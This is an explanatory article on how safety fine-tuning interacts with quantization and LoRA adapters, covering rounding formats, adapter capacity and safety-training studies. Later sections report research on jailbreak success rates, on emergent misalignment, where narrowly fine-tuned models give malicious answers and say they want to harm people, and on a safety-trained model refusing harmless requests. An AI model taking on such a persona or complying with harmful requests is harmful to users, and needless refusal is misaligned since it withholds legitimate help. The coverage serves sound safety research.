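# How behavioural fine-tuning interacts with quantization and low-rank adaptation

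## What do behavioural fine-tuning, quantization and low-rank adaptation each do?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of the memory it uses while running holds its weights, or parameters, which are a very long list of numbers. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) starts with a single weight, where an input of 2.0 is multiplied by a weight of 0.5 to give an output of 1.0. Real models perform billions of these multiplications, arranged in layers, and each layer stores its weights in a few large rectangular tables called weight matrices.

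After the first and longest stage of training, developers commonly do three further things to a model's weights. Behavioural fine-tuning is more training, meant to shape what the model does, including whether it follows instructions, which requests it refuses, its style and how it uses tools. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits by rounding them to a limited set of values. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to fine-tune with fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added numbers. The same model often undergoes all three, and different people often carry them out.

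### From pretraining to a chat model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, attributes most of the model's knowledge to this stage. After pretraining, the model continues documents well but doesn't reliably answer questions.

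Everything after that is post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People collect prompts together with good responses, and training continues on those pairs. For a prompt x and a desired response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the quantity to minimize is

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gives high probability to the response that the developer wanted. The formula is the same as in pretraining. What differs is the data, and *WildTrace* (2026) describes the aim as teaching a model to follow instructions in the desired format and style.

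Preference training uses comparisons between answers instead of example answers to copy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or new answers generated during training.

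Reinforcement learning also works without human preferences when a program can check the result. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) documents an open recipe that applies supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last phase, the prompts are mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints, and a fixed rule decides whether the model receives a reward. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two methods by the source of the text, which experts write in supervised fine-tuning and the model generates in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore cannot strengthen an attempt the model never makes, as *What Broke & Why* stresses. The same book notes that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training.

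Whatever the mixture, fine-tuning produces a new set of weights. The update is the new weights minus the old ones. All the behaviour that fine-tuning added, including refusals, comes from this update.

### A loss on behaviour and a measure of closeness

People who do behavioural fine-tuning decide what the model should do, while people who do efficiency work take that behaviour as given and try to achieve it with less memory or computation. Dividing the work this way can cause problems because the two jobs optimize different quantities.

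In fine-tuning the loss is about responses. A better score means that the model more often produces, or ranks higher, the answer that the developer asked for. Quantization has no such term. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, a widely used method for rounding large models, state the aim for one layer as finding the rounded matrix Ŵ that minimizes

‖WX − ŴX‖²

W is the layer's original weight matrix, and X holds the layer's inputs when the model runs on a small sample of text called the calibration dataset. The best Ŵ produces the outputs closest to the original outputs. A perfect copy of the model would keep all of the original's behaviour, including any refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent and any rudeness.

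No low-bit copy is perfect, and the formula weighs an error only by its size in the layer's output, added up over the calibration text. An error that turns a refusal into an answer counts no more than an equally large one that swaps two synonyms. The choice of calibration text also matters. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023), which presents another popular rounding method, uses pretraining data to avoid favouring any one task. This is sensible for preserving general ability, but such a sample probably contains few harmful requests in chat form. A low error is therefore some reason to expect the copy to behave like the original on ordinary text, but a weaker reason to expect this on the unusual prompts that safety training targets.

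Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) point out in *LoRA* that their method does not depend on the training objective. It limits the form of the weight update but does not change the loss function, so a developer can use it for supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning.

### Rounding weights to a grid

The simplest kind of quantization fits in one line. Lin and colleagues write it as

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

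where w is a weight, N is the number of bits and max|w| is the largest absolute value among the weights that share the grid. Δ is the rounding step, the distance between two neighbouring values that the format can store.

For example, to round the weights −0.08, 0.0234, 0.051 and −0.004 to 4 bits, the software first divides the largest absolute value by 8, which gives a step of Δ = 0.08/8 = 0.01. Dividing the weights by Δ gives −8, 2.34, 5.1 and −0.4, which round to −8, 2, 5 and 0. The file stores these integers along with Δ, which in this role is called the scale. To use the weights, the software multiplies the integers by Δ and gets −0.08, 0.02, 0.05 and 0. The rounding error, meaning the quantized weight minus the original, is −0.0034 for the second weight and 0.004 for the last. Its size is at most half a step for weights within the range of the grid. Signed 4-bit integers run from −8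 to 7, so a weight of +0.08 would round to 8, which is out of range. Implementations either clip such values to 7, which here gives an error of a whole step, or choose a slightly larger Δ.

Now suppose the first weight had been −0.8. The step becomes 0.1, so 0.0234 rounds to 0 and 0.051 rounds to 0.1. This one outlier makes the grid too coarse for its neighbours. The remedy is to split each matrix into small groups, or blocks, and give each its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its own group. Lin and colleagues test groups of 128 weights. The standard formats in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, use blocks of 32 (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*).

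Scales also take up memory. One 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight, which is substantial when the weight itself has only 4. Using more bits for each weight quickly improves accuracy, however. Kurt gives the usual approximation that the variance of the rounding error is Δ²/12, so one more bit, which halves Δ, cuts the variance to about a quarter.

### Number formats

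The grid doesn't have to be evenly spaced. A floating-point number splits its bits into a sign, an exponent that sets the rough size, and a mantissa (or significand) that sets the fine detail. More exponent bits widen the range, and more mantissa bits narrow the gaps between values. The format called E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, plus the sign.

| Format | Bits per value | What it can store |
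|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 8 exponent and 7 mantissa bits; 128 values between one power of two and the next |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 exponent and 3 mantissa bits; 8 values between one power of two and the next; largest value 448 |
| INT4 | 4, plus a share of the group's scale | the integers −8 to 7, evenly spaced, times the scale |
| NVFP4 | 4.5, scale included | 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6, times a scale for each 16 values |

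BF16 is the usual format for releasing a model, and "full precision" below means this 16-bit version, before quantization. FP8 has become common in training as well as serving.

NVFP4 is the newest of the four. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes two levels of scaling. A 32-bit scale for the whole matrix brings all the numbers into a workable range, and then an FP8 scale for each block of 16 maps the block's largest value onto 6, the top of the 4-bit grid. Each number takes 4.5 bits to store, 4 for the value and 8/16 for its share of the block scale (*AutoEMatic*, 2026). Before scaling, neighbouring grid values are 0.5 apart near zero and 2 apart at the top, between 4 and 6, so a large weight has a bigger rounding step than a small one in the same block.

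A rival format, MXFP4, uses the same sixteen 4-bit codes. It groups values into blocks of 32, each with a scale that must be a power of two, and takes 4.25 bits per value. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, warns that two files can contain the same 4-bit codes but decode to different weights because their scales differ.

### Ways of choosing the rounded values

Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds the numbers in a trained model without training it further, sometimes using a small calibration dataset.

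*Round-to-nearest* applies the formula above to every weight separately and needs no data at all.

*GPTQ* rounds a weight matrix one column at a time. After rounding each column, it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error. The calibration inputs determine the size of each adjustment. Frantar and colleagues processed models of about 175 billion weights this way in roughly four hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

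*AWQ* builds on the observation that a few of a layer's channels, those with large inputs, matter much more than the rest. It multiplies the weights in those channels by a factor s before rounding and divides the matching inputs by s. Without rounding, this would leave the product unchanged; with rounding, it reduces the error in the product by a factor of about s. Lin and colleagues tested 3-bit weights on OPT-6.7B, an older open model. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.86 to 23.54 with round-to-nearest but only to 11.39 with AWQ.

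*GGUF* is a file format, though people often mistake it for a rounding method. Hugging Face's *GGUF* documentation describes a single file that holds a model's weights and metadata. The copy of the specification hosted by Debian allows dozens of number types, from BF16 to MXFP4. These include the "K-quants", such as Q4_K, which arrange weights in super-blocks of 256, each divided into smaller groups. The file format alone doesn't determine how coarsely a model's weights are rounded, so one also needs to know the build, meaning a quantized copy made with one method, format and bit width.

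Quantization-aware training (QAT) is the alternative to rounding the weights only after training. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setup. The training software keeps a full-precision master copy of the weights, rounds them for every forward pass, and computes the loss from the rounded version, so that training can compensate for the rounding. Rounding is a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, which would stall training. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, treats rounding as if it did nothing when computing gradients. The master copy also accumulates changes that are too small to move a weight to the next grid value and that would be lost if the software stored only rounded weights. Rounding a model after fine-tuning can erase small fine-tuning changes in the same way.

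Some quantization methods round only the weights, and others also round the activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between layers. The shorthand W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations.

### How much memory this saves

In a model with 8 billion weights, the weights occupy 16 gigabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) each. At 4 bits each, they occupy 4 gigabytes, or 4.5 with NVFP4's scales. Fayyaz (2026) points out in *Understanding W8A8 INT8 LLM quantization* that the GPU also needs memory for the text it is processing, so total memory use falls by a smaller proportion than weight memory does.

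Actual file sizes are close to these estimates. Kurt made 13 builds of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta that had already been fine-tuned. The 16-bit file was 14.96 GiB (16.1 gigabytes). The Q4_K_M build was 69.41% smaller, at about 4.9 gigabytes. That averages 4.9 bits per weight, partly because llama.cpp keeps some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Text generation also sped up from 2.83 to 5.12 tokens per second on a server without a GPU, where speed depends largely on how fast the weights move from memory to the processor.

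The average score on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, common sense, instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness, fell only slightly, from 69.47 to 69.15. But none of the five tests whether a model declines a harmful request.

### Low-rank adaptation

Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and learns an added change in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

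W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank, which developers choose to be small. The constant α scales the change to W. Together, A and B are called the adapter. Hu and colleagues start A with random values and B with zeros, so the product BA is zero at first and training begins from exactly the original model.

Full fine-tuning of a 4096 × 4096 matrix adjusts 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 adapter for the same matrix has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses these sizes as an example. Ranks vary in practice, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, the documentation of a commercial fine-tuning service, gives a default of 32, which would mean 262,144 numbers for the same matrix.

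LoRA mainly saves memory during training. A standard optimizer needs a gradient and two running averages for every trained weight, and LoRA trains only the adapter's weights. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA reduced the GPU memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file holding the fine-tuning result shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

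LoRA compresses the update but leaves the served model at its original size. Running an adapted GPT-3 still requires the 350-gigabyte base model, as Hu and colleagues say in a footnote. Merging the adapter into the base model does not shrink it either, because the product BA has the same dimensions as W, and so does their sum. LoRA does save storage for someone who keeps many variants. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 need about 354 gigabytes as one base model plus adapters, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies.

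*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) combines an adapter with a quantized base. It stores the frozen weights in NF4, a 4-bit format whose sixteen values follow the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights tend to have. The software expands each matrix to BF16 when a computation needs it, multiplies, and adds the contribution of the adapter, which stays in 16 bits. Gradients pass back through the quantized base but change only the adapter. Fine-tuning a model with 65 billion weights this way takes less than 48 gigabytes of memory, while ordinary fine-tuning takes more than 780. In the paper's example of a model with 7 billion weights, the 4-bit base takes up 5,048 megabytes and the adapter 26.

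QLoRA resembles quantization-aware training in that the loss reflects the rounding of the base weights. But in QLoRA those weights stay fixed, and the adapter itself isn't rounded. If the developer serves the 4-bit base alongside the adapter, quantization makes the served model small.

### The usual order of work

A typical open-weight model reaches its users by this route:

1. The developer pretrains a base model.
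2. The developer, or someone who has downloaded the base model, fine-tunes it, with or without LoRA.
3. If there is an adapter, someone merges it, computing W + (α/r)BA for each matrix and saving the result as an ordinary 16-bit model.
4. Someone quantizes the merged model into one or more builds.
5. A company, or a person with a laptop, serves one of the builds.

Different people may do different steps. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) compares the sharing of adapters to a software supply chain: public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, and people merge them into base models they did not train, without access to the adapters' training data. The GGUF specification has separate metadata fields for a model's author and the person who quantized it.

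The order also varies. Some operators skip the merge and keep adapters separate so that they can swap them between requests. QLoRA quantizes the model before fine-tuning. NVIDIA used low precision even earlier, pretraining a 12-billion-weight model largely in NVFP4. That model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the same model pretrained in FP8. Some developers now make quantization part of the fine-tuning stage.

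The term "post-training" is confusing because it has two meanings. On its own, it means the training that follows pretraining, which covers supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. In "post-training quantization", it means after all training is finished. Frantar and colleagues use this second term for methods that compress a model in one shot, without retraining. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, had already been through post-training in the first sense when Kurt applied post-training quantization to it.

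## How much behaviour can a low-rank update change?

A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters, while the model itself has 8 billion. In most experiments on ordinary post-training, low-rank adaptation changes behaviour nearly as much as full fine-tuning does. However, the two methods leave the weights in different states, which affects what the model forgets and how far the effects of narrow training spread.

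A low-rank update still changes nearly every weight. With rank 1, the change to the weight in row i and column j is α × bᵢ × aⱼ, where α is a constant. These changes cannot vary independently, because every row of the update is a multiple of the same row.

### Where adapters match full fine-tuning

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using adapters with ranks from 1 to 512. For supervised fine-tuning, they used one dataset of instruction following and one of worked reasoning. The best learning rate, which scales each weight update, differs between the methods, so they searched for it separately in each configuration. They compared losses because benchmark scores are noisier.

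At high ranks, the loss fell along almost the same curve as in full fine-tuning. With lower-rank adapters, the loss followed that curve at first and then fell more slowly. The higher the rank, the later this slowdown began. Schulman and colleagues think it began when the adapters ran out of capacity.

Besides very large datasets, they found that LoRA did worse in two conditions. The first was large batches, meaning many examples per training step. Raising the rank didn't help, so the cause is probably that a product of two matrices is difficult to train. The second was following the original LoRA paper's recommendation to put adapters only on the attention layers, which move information between tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters with 250 million parameters did worse than adapters with 240 million on the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the model's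 weights.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Its fit across 14 models gave a factor of 9.8, for which it has no adequate theoretical explanation. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found roughly the same factor on small datasets. This matters for older comparisons, because someone who reuses the full fine-tuning rate for LoRA will get a worse adapter and may blame the rank. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (Chen, Bai and Ye, 2026) found that LoRA was more sensitive to the learning rate than to its other settings, and that with good settings, plain LoRA matched or beat most of its proposed improvements.

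### One bit per attempt

Schulman and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the Llama-3.1-8B base model on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. Even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B gave the same result.

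They had expected this from an argument about information. In a policy-gradient method, the model writes an answer, a checker rewards it, and the update is

G = S · Adv

S is the direction in weight space that makes this answer more probable. Adv, the advantage, measures how much better the reward was than expected. Given the current model, S carries no information about the rule that decides rewards, since the model wrote the answer before the checker saw it. Anything the update reveals about that rule must come through Adv:

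I(G ; R | history) ≤ H(Adv)

The left side is the information the update gives about the reward rule R, and H(Adv) is the entropy of the advantage, or how much information it can carry. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, H(Adv) is about one bit per attempt, however long the answer.

In the mathematics experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. At no more than one bit per attempt, that gives at most 320,000 bits. Earlier work estimated that whole networks can store 2 bits per parameter. If the same is true of adapters, one with 3 million parameters can hold 6 million bits. Supervised fine-tuning can require much more storage than the mathematics experiment did. Its text carries around 1 bit per token, so memorizing 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each could take 10 million bits. Learning a general behaviour from those answers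 should take far less, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

The argument shows that a small adapter has enough capacity to store what a model learns from rewards, but not that training will find the right weights. Schulman and colleagues add that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods.

### How the argument has held up

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured storage directly by training adapters to memorize random tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorization. Adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter on a very small model and 2.0 to 2.5 on two Qwen2.5 models, close to the assumed figure. For the same number of parameters, MLP adapters stored 1.5 times as much as attention adapters on the small model and over four times as much on Qwen2.5-0.5B. This may partly explain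 why attention-only adapters do worse.

Tan and colleagues then trained the same rank-4 adapter on three-digit addition, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. Both reached about 94% accuracy or slightly more, but supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, compared with 57 for GRPO. In a second task, the training data included random codes that the model had to memorize. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, while GRPO stored none because the model almost never guessed them.

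The one-bit limit is therefore tightest for answers that the model rarely produces. When the model already produces an answer often, each reward reinforces the whole answer. Training a small adapter this way can probably strengthen a refusal that the model already gives sometimes, but it is a poor way to teach unfamiliar facts.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter that learns a few parameters and uses fixed matrices to spread them over all the adapted layers. With 13 trained parameters, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached 83%. Llama 3 models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters for the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the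 model already has the knowledge and only needs a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. They also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Either way, the training probably brings out an ability the model already had.

Other replications found mostly similar results. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments, reports that a rank-1 adapter on the 3-billion-weight SmolLM3 matched the reward curve of full fine-tuning. In *SRPO* (2026), a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a mathematics competition. Outside mathematics, the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a study of RLHF on LLaMA-7B in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning.

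Two results from late 2026 are harder to reconcile with the others. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B at eight ranks. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1 and 77.3% at rank 32, then fell to 73.1% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128. Choosing a large rank to be safe can therefore reduce accuracy. These figures come from single runs under a fixed recipe, whereas Schulman and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank and saw almost identical curves. The collapse therefore looks like unstable training, which fits a remark in *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) that reinforcement learning needs less capacity than supervised fine-tuning but becomes unstable more easily.

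The second comes from *Judging the Judges* (2026), where other language models assigned graded rewards using written rubrics. This is closer to shaping behaviour than mathematics is. As the reward signal improved, full fine-tuning scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330, but a rank-32 adapter scored 0.295 each time. The paper suggests the adapter ran out of capacity. That seems doubtful, because a graded reward carries only a few more bits than a right-or-wrong one. The adapter's answers were also two to four times shorter on average, so it may have learned more slowly within the same compute budget.

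Small adapters may also work partly because reinforcement learning and DPO would make a nearly low-rank change anyway. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that updates from reinforcement learning are close to low-rank even without LoRA. It attributes this to training on the model's own answers and to safeguards that limit the size of each update. Updates from DPO show a similar structure.

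### Equal scores, different weights

Two models can score the same on a task and still have changed in different ways. To compare the changes, researchers use the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the input points along a singular vector v, multiplies the result by a singular value σ, and outputs it along another singular vector u. Parts with a large σ have the most influence on the output. A rank-r adapter adds at most r parts to this sum.

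*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared these directions before and after fine-tuning in LLaMA2-7B, trained on code or mathematics, and in RoBERTa, a small, older model for classifying text. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing directions. LoRA also added strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the originals. A singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. In LLaMA2-7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but the mathematics model had none at rank 2,048.

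Intruders matter because of forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, but in their experiments it also learned less. Shuttleworth and colleagues found less forgetting with LoRA even when both methods reached equal accuracy on the new task, so weaker learning does not fully explain the difference.

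However, the advantage depends on the settings. At high learning rates, LoRA produced more intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning, with no gain in test accuracy. Tuning the learning rate only for the new task may therefore damage the model's other abilities.

One experiment tested whether intruders cause forgetting by shrinking the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, shrinking these intruders to 30% of their size lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and reduced forgetting by a third. Shrinking original directions of similar strength instead increased forgetting. This is good evidence that intruders cause forgetting and that much of their size is unnecessary for the task.

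LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, but repeated fine-tuning reverses this. The team trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence and merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank tested. RoBERTa is very different from a modern chat model, but developers who merge one adapter after another have reason to check for this effect.

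### Training refusals with an adapter

In 2025, two groups used LoRA for safety training itself. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, studied the "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability when developers teach a reasoning model to refuse. They trained three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on harmful requests paired with refusals. The models had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They tested safety on 310 harmful requests and reasoning on mathematics, science and programming.

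Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 adapters on the MLP layers made them about as safe and kept reasoning close to its original level. Reasoning dropped slightly in a few cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model on programming. Higher ranks did not improve the trade-off between safety and reasoning. Adapting only 16 middle layers was often enough.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman think refusal needs a change in only a few directions, while full fine-tuning moves the weights in many. They estimated that the full update to the 14-billion-weight model had a stable rank (roughly, the number of directions that carry most of the change) of 40 to 100 in most layers. In a simplified mathematical model, they derive

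loss of the old ability ∝ (excess rank) / (dimension of the old ability)

where excess rank is the rank beyond what the new task needs. A complex ability such as reasoning should therefore tolerate an adapter that is larger than necessary. The same theory predicts less benefit when the ability to preserve is simpler. When they tried LoRA on an ordinary instruction-tuned model, it no longer avoided the trade-off.

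Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, got better results on such models. They trained three instruction-tuned models to refuse 4,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They compared full fine-tuning on the safety data alone, full fine-tuning with 12,000 general examples mixed in, and LoRA on the safety data alone. The table shows results for two of the models. The jailbreak column gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. MMLU tests knowledge, and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

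| Model and training | Jailbreak success | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| Full, mixed data | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| Full, mixed data | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
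| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 |

Llama's MMLU score fell to 9.34, below the score of about 25 expected from guessing at four-choice questions. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model often refused harmless requests, so the fall does not mean that it forgot most of what it knew.

LoRA kept far more ability than full fine-tuning on the same data, but it blocked fewer jailbreaks, particularly on Qwen. The safety gap was wider with DPO, where Qwen's jailbreak rate was 29.40% after LoRA and 15.95% after full fine-tuning on the same safety data. LoRA may keep more ability partly because it changes the model less, so a fairer test would compare the methods at equal jailbreak rates. Xue and Mirzasoleiman come closer to this by plotting safety against reasoning after every pass through the data.

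Mou and colleagues also trained in three rounds, adding new types of jailbreak each time. LoRA cut Llama's jailbreak rate from 18.30% to 1.50%, while its MMLU score fell only from 54.48 to 53.70. This is better than the RoBERTa experiment would suggest, perhaps because all three rounds trained the same behaviour.

They attribute their results to the directions that LoRA adds for safety being nearly at right angles to those the model already uses, so that the two interfere little. But Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute forgetting to added directions that are unlike the originals. The size of the added directions could reconcile the two findings, since shrinking the intruders removed much of the forgetting. Nobody has yet measured both effects in one safety-trained model.

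### Narrow training, broad effects

A small adapter can also change far more than its trainer intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements about wanting to harm people. This effect, called emergent misalignment, appeared in about 20% of GPT-4o's answers and 4.7% of answers from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which they trained with rank-32 adapters. The 20% comes from eight questions that they picked afterwards as interesting. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, GPT-4o's rate was 6%.

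Later that year, Turner and colleagues produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter. They used several kinds of training data, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

A higher-rank update does not necessarily cause more misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code at four ranks. The share of misaligned answers to general questions was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning gave about 0.3%. The rate of insecure code rose unevenly, from 1.4% at rank 1 to 5.4% at rank 64.

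Drake and Eberstadt propose that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn the narrow skill separately. It instead strengthens a direction in the model's internal activity that already corresponds to a generally malicious character, because this also makes insecure code somewhat more likely. With more capacity, training can build the narrow skill on its own. The pattern did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions, which showed almost no effect from insecure code at any rank. With openly harmful medical advice, full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-weight model produced about 22% misaligned answers, so full fine-tuning does not protect against misalignment in every case. Drake and Eberstadt also studied only one model family.

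Emergent misalignment is also less common than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained rank-32 adapters on 12 open models and compared the effects of insecure and secure code. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned in both of their training runs, and three more did so in one of two runs. The effect appeared late, after the model had learned 93% of the coding task on average. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned.

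Both consistent cases had more than 200 billion weights, but that is not a general threshold. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) induced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B by training both rank-1 and rank-32 adapters on risky financial advice. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the effect and protect the model against further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Claims that a little good data repairs such a model therefore need checking for superficial differences between the good and bad examples, such as length.

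Rao and colleagues also ran StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. Their adapters made the model give harmful answers to ordinary questions but left its responses to harmful requests largely unchanged, so measuring only the refusal rate can miss this kind of damage.

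## Does fine-tuning with adapters wear down safety training?

Most people who fine-tune a chat model want it to do one job better, such as translating or solving arithmetic problems. They usually start from an aligned model, which its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests. The model often refuses fewer of these requests after fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data contain none of them. In some experiments the model becomes safer instead, and the size of the change depends on the model, the training settings and the test.

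Most studies report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer. Researchers usually use another model to judge whether an answer is harmful.

### The first reports

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions weakened the safety of aligned chat models, even though the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In 2024, Peng and colleagues described a "safe basin", a region of weight space around the aligned model where the model still refuses harmful requests. Further training can move the weights outside this region. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filtering out toxic text does not prevent safety loss from harmless data, because there is nothing toxic to remove.

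Later work on training for a single task concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *DataRx*. They suspect that those experiments used low learning rates and models with strong safety training.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*DataRx* trained rank-16 adapters on seven ordinary tasks, with roughly 7,000 to 10,000 examples each. After training, the attack success rate, averaged over the tasks and three safety tests, was 20.24% for Llama-3-8B, 19.06% for Qwen2.5-7B and 78.75% for Mistral-7B. The original models had scored 12.75%, 9.5% and 65.5% on one of those tests, so Mistral was already easy to attack before fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the loss of safety much larger in all three models but usually improved task accuracy, so people who tune the learning rate for accuracy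 alone will tend to choose the riskier setting.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found that longer training weakened safety. The attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.5% before fine-tuning, 14.5% after 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems, and 45% after 20 passes through a set of database queries.

*Skin-Deep* (2026) reports far larger losses of safety. Before fine-tuning, five of its seven models complied with at most 4% of harmful requests. After LoRA training on 25 harmless examples, all seven complied with 96% to 100%. The *DataRx* adapters were trained on hundreds of times more data and did less damage, so the number of examples is a poor guide to the risk.

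Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), LoRA often improved safety, while methods that train an artificial prompt instead of an adapter tended to reduce it. Training settings made little difference in that study, unlike in *DataRx*.

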